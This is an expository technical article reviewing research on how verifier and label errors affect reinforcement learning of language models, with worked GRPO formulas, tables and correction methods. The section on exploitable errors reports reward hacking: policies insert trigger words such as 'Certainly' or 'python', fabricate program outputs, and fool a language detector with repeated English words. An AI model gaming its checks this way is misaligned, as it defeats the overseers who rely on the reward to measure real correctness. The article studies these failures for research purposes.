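The effect of verifier errors on training depends on their pattern as well as their frequency. Random errors affect right answers with one fixed probability and wrong answers with another, regardless of what else the rollout contains. Label errors are mistakes in the answer key. If the key gives 21 for 5 + 2 × 3, the verifier rewards every rollout that adds first and rejects every rollout that reaches 11. Exploitable errors are false positives that the policy can learn to trigger, for example because the verifier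 accepts any solution containing a certain word. In a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, label errors gradually lower accuracy, and exploitable errors can stall training or destroy abilities the policy already had.

### How random errors shrink the signal

Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the probability that the verifier accepts a right rollout, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If a share p of a large group is right, the average reward is

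$$q = p\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{FPR} + Jp, \qquad J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

GRPO subtracts this average, q, as its baseline. The average advantage is then TPR − q = J(1−p) for a correct rollout and FPR − q = −Jp for an incorrect one. A perfect verifier would give 1−p and −p, so random errors multiply both by J and leave the direction of the expected gradient unchanged. Rewards given to correct and incorrect rollouts at the same rate cancel out, because they raise the baseline by as much as they raise the rewards.

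Suppose that the verifier accepts 90% of right rollouts and 30% of wrong ones, and that half the rollouts are right. Then J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is 0.6, and the average reward is also 0.6. After GRPO subtracts the average reward, right and wrong rollouts have average advantages of ±0.3, compared with ±0.5 under a perfect verifier. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, which is 0.49 here and would be 0.5 with a perfect verifier, so the average advantages become ±0.61 instead of ±1. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, the expected gradient shrinks to Jσ/σ̃ times its value under a perfect verifier, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ that of the observed ones.

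The verifier's errors weaken the signal in the gradient but leave the noise about the same. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages a variance of 1 under either verifier, so each rollout adds about as much noise as before. Averaging over n rollouts improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n, so matching the ratio of a perfect verifier takes 1/0.61², or roughly 2.7, times as many rollouts. This estimate assumes that groups are large enough for their mean and standard deviation to be close to the expected values, and that right and wrong rollouts have gradients of similar size. It also neglects the square of the expected gradient, which is small compared with the variance.

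Under the same approximation, the harm from verifier errors is very different for problems that the policy rarely solves. The table compares three verifiers, all with J = 0.6, at a success rate of 50% and at the success rates of the 20-step and 40-step chains with 90% accuracy per step.

| Success rate | TPR 0.9, FPR 0.3 | False negatives only (TPR 0.6, FPR 0) | False positives only (TPR 1, FPR 0.4) |
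|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times | 2.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 12% | 6.1 times | 1.8 times | 6.5 times |
| 1.5% | 41 times | 1.7 times | 46 times |

When successes are rare, false negatives only make rewarded successes somewhat rarer, but false positives can make most rewards undeserved. For the 40-step chain with a perfect verifier, all eight rollouts get the same reward in 89% of groups. With a false-positive rate of 0.3, 95% of groups contain a mixture of rewards, though in most of them every rollout is wrong. The updates from these all-wrong groups cancel on average but add noise. Long exact chains are therefore especially sensitive to random false positives, at least until the policy solves them fairly often. When the policy is almost always right, false negatives do more harm.

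### Learning, drift and anti-learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this analysis to a whole training run. They treat each problem as a choice among a few recurring ways of solving it, some right and some wrong, and follow the average update in very small steps. With one right and one wrong approach, the success rate p changes as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

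where η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1−p) comes from the gradient, and the other from converting a change in the logits into a change in probability. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which of three regimes applies:

- If J is above zero, the policy learns, and its success rate climbs toward 100%.
- If J is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong rollouts equally often. The policy drifts, moved only by the luck of sampling.
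- If J is below zero, the verifier favours wrong rollouts. Rad and colleagues call the result anti-learning, because accuracy falls toward zero.

As long as J is positive, the model predicts that noise changes the speed of learning but not where it ends. Halving J roughly doubles the number of steps. The slowdown gets worse late in training. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of wrong rollouts eventually falls in proportion to 1/t². With random false negatives, it falls only in proportion to 1/t, because rare failures are harder to distinguish when some right answers also go unrewarded. Cutting the share to a tenth then multiplies the training time by ten instead of about three.

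To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and corrupted the rewards at various rates. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. After two passes through the data, though, accuracy was still lower with noisy rewards than with correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for correct rewards. That order fits the view that false positives do more harm than false negatives when success rates are low.

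Whether a noisy run would ever catch up also depends on the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. Errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the balance between the two shifts. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the success rate then settles at a lower level, which satisfies

$$p = \left[1 + \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\exp\!\left(-\frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma(p)}\right)\right]^{-1}$$

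where p₀ is the success rate of the reference model and β the weight of the penalty. The formula predicts a large loss only when the penalty is strong. For a reference model that succeeds 20% of the time and the verifier with rates of 0.9 and 0.3, a weight of 1 lowers the final success rate from 68% to 46%, while a weight of 0.1 leaves both above 99%.

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra computation makes up for verifier errors. They trained two small Qwen models on grade-school word problems, injected false positives and false negatives into the rewards, and increased the number of rollouts per problem. The accuracy gap between training with and without these errors persisted. But in Rad and colleagues' equation, more rollouts make each update less noisy without making it larger on average, so the experiment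 does not show whether longer training would have closed the gap.

### What it costs to flip 40% of the rewards

The claim that reinforcement learning tolerates very noisy rewards is based largely on experiments by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics using PPO, with no penalty for diverging from the reference model. They reversed the reward of every rollout for a random share of the questions, giving 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones. With 40% of questions flipped, J is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. With 50% flipped, J is zero and training failed, consistent with the drift regime.

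Much of that 67-point gain did not depend on the verifier, though. In another run, Lv and colleagues never checked the answers and rewarded only phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21% before it declined. The peak was 5.6 points higher with correct rewards and 1.8 points higher with 40% of the rewards flipped. These are peaks of individual runs, so the exact ratio means little, but it suggests that the flipping removed a good part of what checking the answers contributed.

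Tolerance also varied between models. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues conclude that only models that already reason well are robust to noise. When they trained on open-ended questions, the policy from an 85% accurate reward model had only a 4% net advantage in head-to-head comparisons over the policy from a 75% accurate one, but a 65% accurate reward model produced a clearly worse policy.

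Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected flips of individual rollouts to do less harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on programming tasks that found the opposite. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best reward within 2 points of the run without noise, while flipping 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible explanation involves groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. Under GRPO, flipping all the rewards in such a group still leaves every advantage at zero. But if all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and the verifier flips the reward of one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65.

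### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The results so far all assume that error rates stay fixed while the policy changes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies systematic errors, which depend on the rollout's content. The policy can learn to trigger or avoid these errors, so their rates can change during training.

The experiments used chained sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each problem has exact steps and a known answer, so the researchers could add errors to a perfect verifier and still measure true accuracy throughout. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 training steps, with four rollouts for each of 64 new problems per training step. They set the difficulty so that both models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with correct rewards. The table gives the trained models'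 accuracy on 500 fresh problems.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any rollout containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
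| Accepts any rollout containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. One is a delay, in which the policy learns more slowly but approaches the accuracy it would have reached with correct rewards. Random errors had this effect, although OLMo was still 13.5 points short after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. The systematic false negatives also caused only a delay. When the verifier rejected right answers that used the formula marker, the policy stopped using the marker and then learned normally.

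In a plateau, accuracy rises but levels off too early. When the verifier accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Rewards in nearly every group then had zero variance, and learning stalled. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy began its solutions with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but getting the sum right added little reward. In both cases, J falls close to zero because the true-positive rate stays high while the false-positive rate rises to nearly the same level.

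In a collapse, the policy loses abilities it already had. The policy trained with "python" as the trigger wrote a short program and made up its output, rather than just inserting the word into a normal solution. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it produced −33.05.

The difference between the two words lies in the behaviour that accompanies them. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

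$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here S is the set of rollouts that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage each rollout would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means rollouts with the trigger tend to be right more often than others. To test how well this predicts the outcome, the researchers trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted a different three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

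| Phrase that earns the reward | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that accompany correct reasoning spread along with it and lead to a plateau. For phrases that accompany errors, the outcome depends on how common they are initially. "Reason step by" is part of the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it disappeared. In Rad and colleagues' model, GRPO concentrates on the approach with the highest initial probability among those that always earn the reward, so correct reasoning may displace a rare trigger before it spreads. Egashira and colleagues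 did not test this explanation.

The verifier's initial error rate predicts little of this. Before training, few rollouts trigger a rare false positive, so a verifier that will cause collapse can have a J close to 1. A verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers at random has a J of 0.5 and does far less damage. Two further experiments make the same point:

- The researchers halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. The smaller range produced fewer false positives at first but a worse outcome, especially for OLMo, probably because it consistently pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.
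- They made the verifier reject every answer written in English, so that nearly all right answers failed at the start. This caused only a delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo fooled the language detector by inserting repeated English words.

How reliably the trigger works also matters. When "python" earned the reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word at all, because a correct solution earned the reward every time. The effect also depends on what the policy tends to write. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and with the same faulty verifier it learned as if there were no error.

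Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step turned plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The three outcomes recurred with different random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But the errors were artificial, and the experiments covered only one arithmetic task.

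Some errors in real verifiers are easier to exploit than others. Language models used as judges can accept responses that contain no real solution, and policies have learned to produce such responses. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed with one judge. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a milder case, in which programming tests let some incorrect programs pass. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gaps in the tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy under stricter tests by only 0.20, and the share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. Passing a weak test with a wrong program requires a different mistake for each problem, so the policy may have had no single exploit to learn. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows theoretically that some reward errors can even help, by keeping a policy from stalling on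 mediocre outputs.

### Wrong answers in the key

Label errors are also systematic, but no single habit lets the policy trigger them on every problem. Earlier studies reported that training on entirely wrong labels worked nearly as well as training on correct ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that many of the labels those studies treated as wrong were correct.

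The labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked as incorrect. Zhu and Kang examined a sample of 20 and found that eight were correct. In some cases the answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form. They asked GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to every problem, compared the labels with these lists using a program and a second model, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems whose labels were truly wrong. They found no errors in a final sample of 100 judgements.

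Compared with training on correct labels, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these labels lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the AIME contest and 8.5 on the AMC contest. Training on them was no better than rewarding the policy only for putting its answer in the required format. Averaged over five benchmarks, the drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with all labels wrong. When given several attempts at each problem, the policy trained only on wrong labels also solved fewer problems than the untrained model, so training had reduced the range of problems it could solve.

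A wrong label can reward the policy for wrong answers. Of the four example rollouts for 5 + 2 × 3, one answered 11, two answered 21 and one answered 10. If the answer key listed 21, GRPO would give an advantage of +1 to both rollouts that added first and −1 to the correct one. On this problem, the verifier would accept no correct rollouts and two thirds of the wrong ones, so J would be −0.67. Rewarding wrong answers is especially likely when the labels come from a model's own mistakes, because the policy already tends to make those mistakes. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the policy received a 149% higher average reward with the wrong labels than with the correct ones.

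Human annotators make such errors as well. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had one author correct the queries and another check the corrections. They changed 372 of the 600, or 62%. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on either the original or the corrected version. Models trained on the original annotations scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower in accuracy on an independently corrected test set than those trained on the corrected ones. Since the two versions contained the same 600 examples, the difference comes from the annotations.

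The losses on MATH-500 are similar in the two studies at comparable noise levels. Scores fell by 3.8 points when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and by a little over 3 points when Zhu and Kang used 50% wrong labels. The findings seem contradictory because Lv and colleagues compare their loss with a gain of about 70 points from a very low starting score, while Zhu and Kang compare theirs with the result from correct labels. The studies used different models and algorithms, so the similarity may be partly coincidence.

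Random flips and wrong labels have different effects as the noise or the amount of data increases. A flip rewards every wrong answer to a question, while a wrong label rewards only one. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label can affect training only if the policy produces rollouts that match it. When no rollout matches a wrong label, the group's rewards have zero variance and the label has no effect. This is one reason a policy can still learn with a share of wrong labels that would stop all learning if the same share of rewards were flipped. However, more data averages out random flips as long as fewer than half the questions are flipped, but not wrong labels that reflect a common mistake, such as adding before multiplying, because the same mistake earns rewards on many problems.

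One of Zhu and Kang's results fits this account less well. When they used random whole numbers as labels, which the policy could match only by accident, accuracy fell to 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Groups without a match should have done no harm. The rare matches may have caused the drop, since a single rewarded rollout in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.9, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

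### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

If the errors are random and their rates are known, one can adjust the rewards to compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The backward correction replaces the observed reward r̃ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

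Suppose the verifier accepts right rollouts at a rate of 0.9 and wrong ones at a rate of 0.3. After correction, an accepted rollout gets a reward of 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.5. A right rollout then receives 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0, as with a perfect verifier. The correction requires knowing both error rates, and dividing by J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, amplifies the noise when J is small.

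The forward correction requires only the false-negative rate. It reweights the rollouts in the gradient so that the expected update points in the same direction as with correct rewards. If the false-negative rate is 0.1, one can weight accepted rollouts by +0.1 and rejected ones by −0.9. The weights of correct rollouts then average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. With a false-positive rate of 0.3, those of wrong rollouts average 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6, which is −J. The expected update therefore moves the policy away from wrong rollouts, and the false-positive rate affects only the size of the update. Because the method doesn't divide by J, it is more stable under heavy noise. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that the rule-based checker rejects.

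GRPO's own normalization complicates both methods. It cancels any fixed shift or rescaling of the rewards, so a backward correction applied to the rewards beforehand has no effect. El Mansouri and colleagues solve this by changing the divisor as well. They start from the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the verifier's errors contribute:

$$Z = \operatorname{Var}(\hat r) - \frac{p\,\mathrm{FNR}(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{J^2}$$

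FNR is the false-negative rate, 1 − TPR, and the average corrected reward estimates p. In the example, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.67, of which 0.42 comes from the verifier's errors and 0.25 from the true rewards. Dividing by √Z restores the expected gradient to its full size.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated a reward model's error rates by setting aside 20% of the training questions, altering half of the correct solutions to make them wrong, and counting how often the reward model misjudged the correct and the altered solutions. The largest gain came with a reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of right ones, where the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming tasks, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong solutions, accuracy rose by 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another. Correcting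 the rewards without the matching change to the divisor gave mixed results and in one case lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8%.

With artificial noise, the correction usually recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Qwen3-4B reached 52.2% on the MATH benchmark with correct rewards. When the verifier accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 40% of right ones, the model scored 24.9% without the correction and 31.6% with it. In some tests on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected noisy rewards than with perfect ones. The theory doesn't predict this, so the correction may affect training in other ways besides removing the bias.

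Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker rejected right answers in certain formats, Cai and colleagues' forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the errors of real verifiers, the gain over an ordinary rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Uncorrected noise also harmed abilities that the training didn't target. In one of Cai and colleagues' runs, a Llama model's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

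Random errors shrink the expected gradient without changing its direction, so a correction mainly restores the size of the reward signal relative to other parts of the update, such as the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. The correction adds no information about which rollouts were right, so in the example with rates of 0.9 and 0.3, a corrected update still needs about 2.7 times as many rollouts to be as precise as an update from a perfect verifier.

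The corrections also assume that one pair of error rates applies to every rollout for a given problem, and in practice to all problems. But errors often cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight rollouts for the same problem, though shared difficulty may explain some of it. Error rates measured on deliberately altered solutions may also differ from those on the policy's own mistakes.

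Wrong labels break the assumption completely. J is 1 on a problem with a correct label and can be negative on one with a wrong label. A scaling factor shared by both problems cannot reverse the update on the second without also reversing it on the first. With 50% wrong labels, the forward correction did no better than plain GRPO, even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rates. On the database queries, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected annotations. Of the remedies Gupta and Joshi surveyed, only rechecking the labels worked against errors in the answer key.

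To catch false negatives, TinyV uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck each answer that the rules reject, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer. Exploitable false positives are harder to handle, because error rates measured before training no longer hold once the policy learns what triggers them. By September 2026, nobody had tested either kind of gradient correction against them. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tried any defence against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or with a few models.

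## What the starting model contributes when rewards are weak

The same faulty reward can improve one model and make another worse. Lv and colleagues' Qwen model, for instance, tolerated a higher rate of flipped rewards than the rate at which their Llama model collapsed. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce text that the model already produces, so the effect of a weak reward depends on what the model tends to write and how often that leads to right answers.

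Rahman, Shen and colleagues examined this dependence in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They compared open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Pretraining for some of the Qwen models included an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. The tasks were mathematics, science and two kinds of computer-generated graph puzzle, which are rare in pretraining text. For each model, they kept only problems that it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 tries, so a lack of initial successes can't explain the failures.

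### Learning from eight problems

In one set of experiments, the answer key was correct but training used as few as eight problems. Rahman and colleagues tracked when the training reward stopped rising. They define the saturation step as the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its maximum for the run:

$$t_{\text{sat}} = \min\{t : \bar r_t \ge 0.99\,\bar r_{\max}\}$$

| Training tasks | Model | Saturation step | Gain in test accuracy by then |
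|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points (MATH-500) |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points (MATH-500) |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 points (SCP-Hard) |
| Science | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 1.8 points (SCP-Hard) |
| Graph puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 19.8 points (Largest Island) |
| Graph puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 1.8 points (Largest Island) |

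A policy can earn full reward on eight problems by memorizing the answers. The Llama models reached their maximum reward quickly without improving much on new problems, and they needed at least 512 training problems to generalize well. The Qwen models improved more slowly on the training problems, while their test accuracy also rose. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models did about as well with eight training problems as with 2,048.

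The pattern has exceptions. On the other graph puzzle, Llama gained 10.1 points and Qwen only 8.3. The Llama models, unlike the Qwen models, had also been instruction-tuned. An untuned model often scores poorly at first because it doesn't follow the answer format, so some of Qwen's larger gains may come from learning the format.

The two families also differed in their tolerance for wrong labels. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct labels with the wrong answer each model gave most often in 96 attempts. Qwen kept its gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced. Llama got worse on those subjects once 50% were replaced, as did Qwen on graph puzzles. Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost identically whatever the share of wrong labels, which suggests that it fitted wrong answers as easily as right ones. The 70% figure may overstate Qwen's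 tolerance, because the researchers treated any answer the verifier rejected as wrong, and Zhu and Kang found many right answers among labels chosen in a similar way.

### Whether the reasoning supports the answer

Rahman and colleagues found that on mathematics, Llama saturated earlier than Qwen even though its rollouts used more varied approaches. The relevant difference was in reasoning faithfulness, the extent to which the written steps support the final answer.

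Suppose a rollout for 5 + 2 × 3 adds first and gets 21. If it then answers 21, it is faithful but wrong. If it answers 11 instead, it is unfaithful but earns the full reward, and reinforcing it makes the answer 11 more likely without teaching the policy to multiply first.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model label each rollout as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, regardless of whether the answer was right. They used 16 rollouts for each of eight problems at selected points in training. On a small sample of outputs from one Qwen model, o3's agreement with two other judges was 0.75 and 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

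On mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct answers had reasoning that supported them. Faithfulness alone did not separate the models on the other two tasks, because nearly all correct science answers had supporting steps in every model, and the two families had similar rates on graph puzzles. The variety of approaches, measured only among faithful rollouts, matched generalization on all three tasks.

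### How reasoning traces rescued a Llama model

If poor reasoning before reinforcement learning causes the failure, better preparation should prevent it. Rahman and colleagues tested this on the untuned Llama-3.2-3B. They trained one copy on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained both versions to imitate solutions to the same 43,500 problems, with or without a long reasoning trace before each solution. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on each resulting model under three separate conditions, using eight problems, 70% wrong labels, or majority votes in place of labels.

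| Preparation | Eight problems | 70% wrong labels | Majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Reasoning traces | Modest gain | No gain | Modest gain |
| Mathematical text, then solutions only | No gain | Modest gain | No gain |
| Mathematical text, then reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

Meta's instruction-tuned version, tested for comparison, stayed flat or got worse in all three settings. Training on traces also delayed saturation and raised faithfulness. It may have helped in other ways too, because the traces had about four times as many tokens as the solutions alone and taught the model to reason at greater length. The experiment therefore shows that preparation matters, but not that faithfulness is the reason. The traces had also been checked for correct final answers, so the improvement relied on good supervision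 at an earlier stage.

### Why random rewards raised accuracy

A coin toss is an extreme case of a weak reward. It accepts right and wrong rollouts equally often, so J is zero and the policy should only drift. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points from a baseline of 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards.

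Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a limit of 20%. A token that starts at 85% stops receiving downward pushes once it falls below 68%. Its upper limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks the upward pushes. A token that starts at 50% can hit limits on both sides, at 40% and 60%, and the two effects roughly cancel. Random rewards could therefore make the policy's most common choices even more common.

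For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of those common choices, writing Python code, was useful. Before training, 65% of the model's solutions included code, which it could not run. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, or roughly half the gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without training, but the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer helped reliably, although some runs improved by chance.

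Wu and colleagues favour a second explanation, test contamination, in which the model saw the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model's rate was zero. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, only correct rewards produced steady gains. The comparison slightly favours correct rewards, because they gave partial credit for close answers and so carried more information than a right-or-wrong reward.

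A third explanation is model strength. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens and calculated that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than the ordinary update. But this calculation compares typical sizes, and ordinary updates cancel on average under random rewards, so a small but consistent push from clipping could still matter. The paper's experiments are harder to reconcile with the clipping explanation, since accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

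Chen and colleagues also saw gains outside the Qwen family. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before training became unstable. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way, although Shao and colleagues had seen it improve slowly. Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination can't explain the gains, but they note that the Llama model's predecessors were also contaminated. The smaller Qwen model's failure to improve similarly shows only that contamination alone is not enough to produce such gains.

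Their theory better explains why training stays stable than why accuracy rises or falls. If c of G rollouts are right, true rewards would give the right ones a total advantage of c(G−c)/G, and random rewards remove all of it in expectation. For a group of 16, this loss is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, but it is also 1.75 when only two are right. A strong model loses little because it had little left to gain, which doesn't explain why its accuracy rises.

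Part of the dispute concerns the starting score. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post from the *Spurious Rewards* project, a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy the model had without its chat template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed what better prompting achieves without training.

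Which mechanism is responsible remains unsettled, and several could operate together, since clipping could amplify memorized answers as well as useful habits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the prompt matters during training too. Random-reward training on sequences of meaningless tokens had very different results with and without a mathematical instruction. None of the three explanations requires the policy to learn new mathematics. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, true rewards still clearly outperformed the weaker substitutes, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

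### Majority votes as labels

Without an answer key, a program can label each problem with the policy's most common answer and reward every rollout that matches it. Most of the rewards can be correct even when most of the labels are wrong, as three invented problems illustrate.

| Right answer | Answers in eight rollouts | Majority label | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11, 11, 11, 11, 11, 21, 21, 10 | 11 (right) | 8 of 8 |
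| 46 | 40, 40, 12, 31, 46, 52, 64, 90 | 40 (wrong) | 5 of 8 |
| 105 | 15, 15, 30, 35, 60, 75, 90, 120 | 15 (wrong) | 6 of 8 |

Only one label in three is correct, but 19 of the 24 rewards are correct, because most wrong answers don't match the wrong label either and are still marked wrong. Gupta and Joshi report the same effect in a real run, where 37% of the labels and 92% of the rewards were correct at the start.

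A high share of correct rewards does not guarantee a helpful update. On the second problem, GRPO gives both rollouts that answered 40 an advantage of +1.73 and the one that answered 46 an advantage of −0.58. J is negative there, and the update moves the policy away from the right answer. Whether training helps overall depends on how such updates combine across problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues for looking for a component that the errors share across a batch. If each wrong majority pushes the policy in a different direction, the pushes may largely cancel.

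Votes are most reliable for answers that are either very common or rare. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers per problem and found that very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, with no clear pattern in between. Voting therefore suits a model that already solves many of the problems. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only the mathematics-specialized Qwen models improved with voting. Rewarding the model's own confidence, measured by how far its token probabilities were from uniform, led to collapse in every setting.

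### How self-generated rewards collapse

*JURY-RL* (2026) points out that when GRPO rewards rollouts for agreeing with the majority, the advantage of each majority rollout shrinks toward zero as the majority grows, while the penalty for each dissenting rollout grows. If 15 of 16 rollouts agree, each of the 15 gets an advantage of +0.26 and the dissenter gets −3.87, even if it has the only correct answer. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that in a simplified process with exact average updates, the policy ends up producing a single output.

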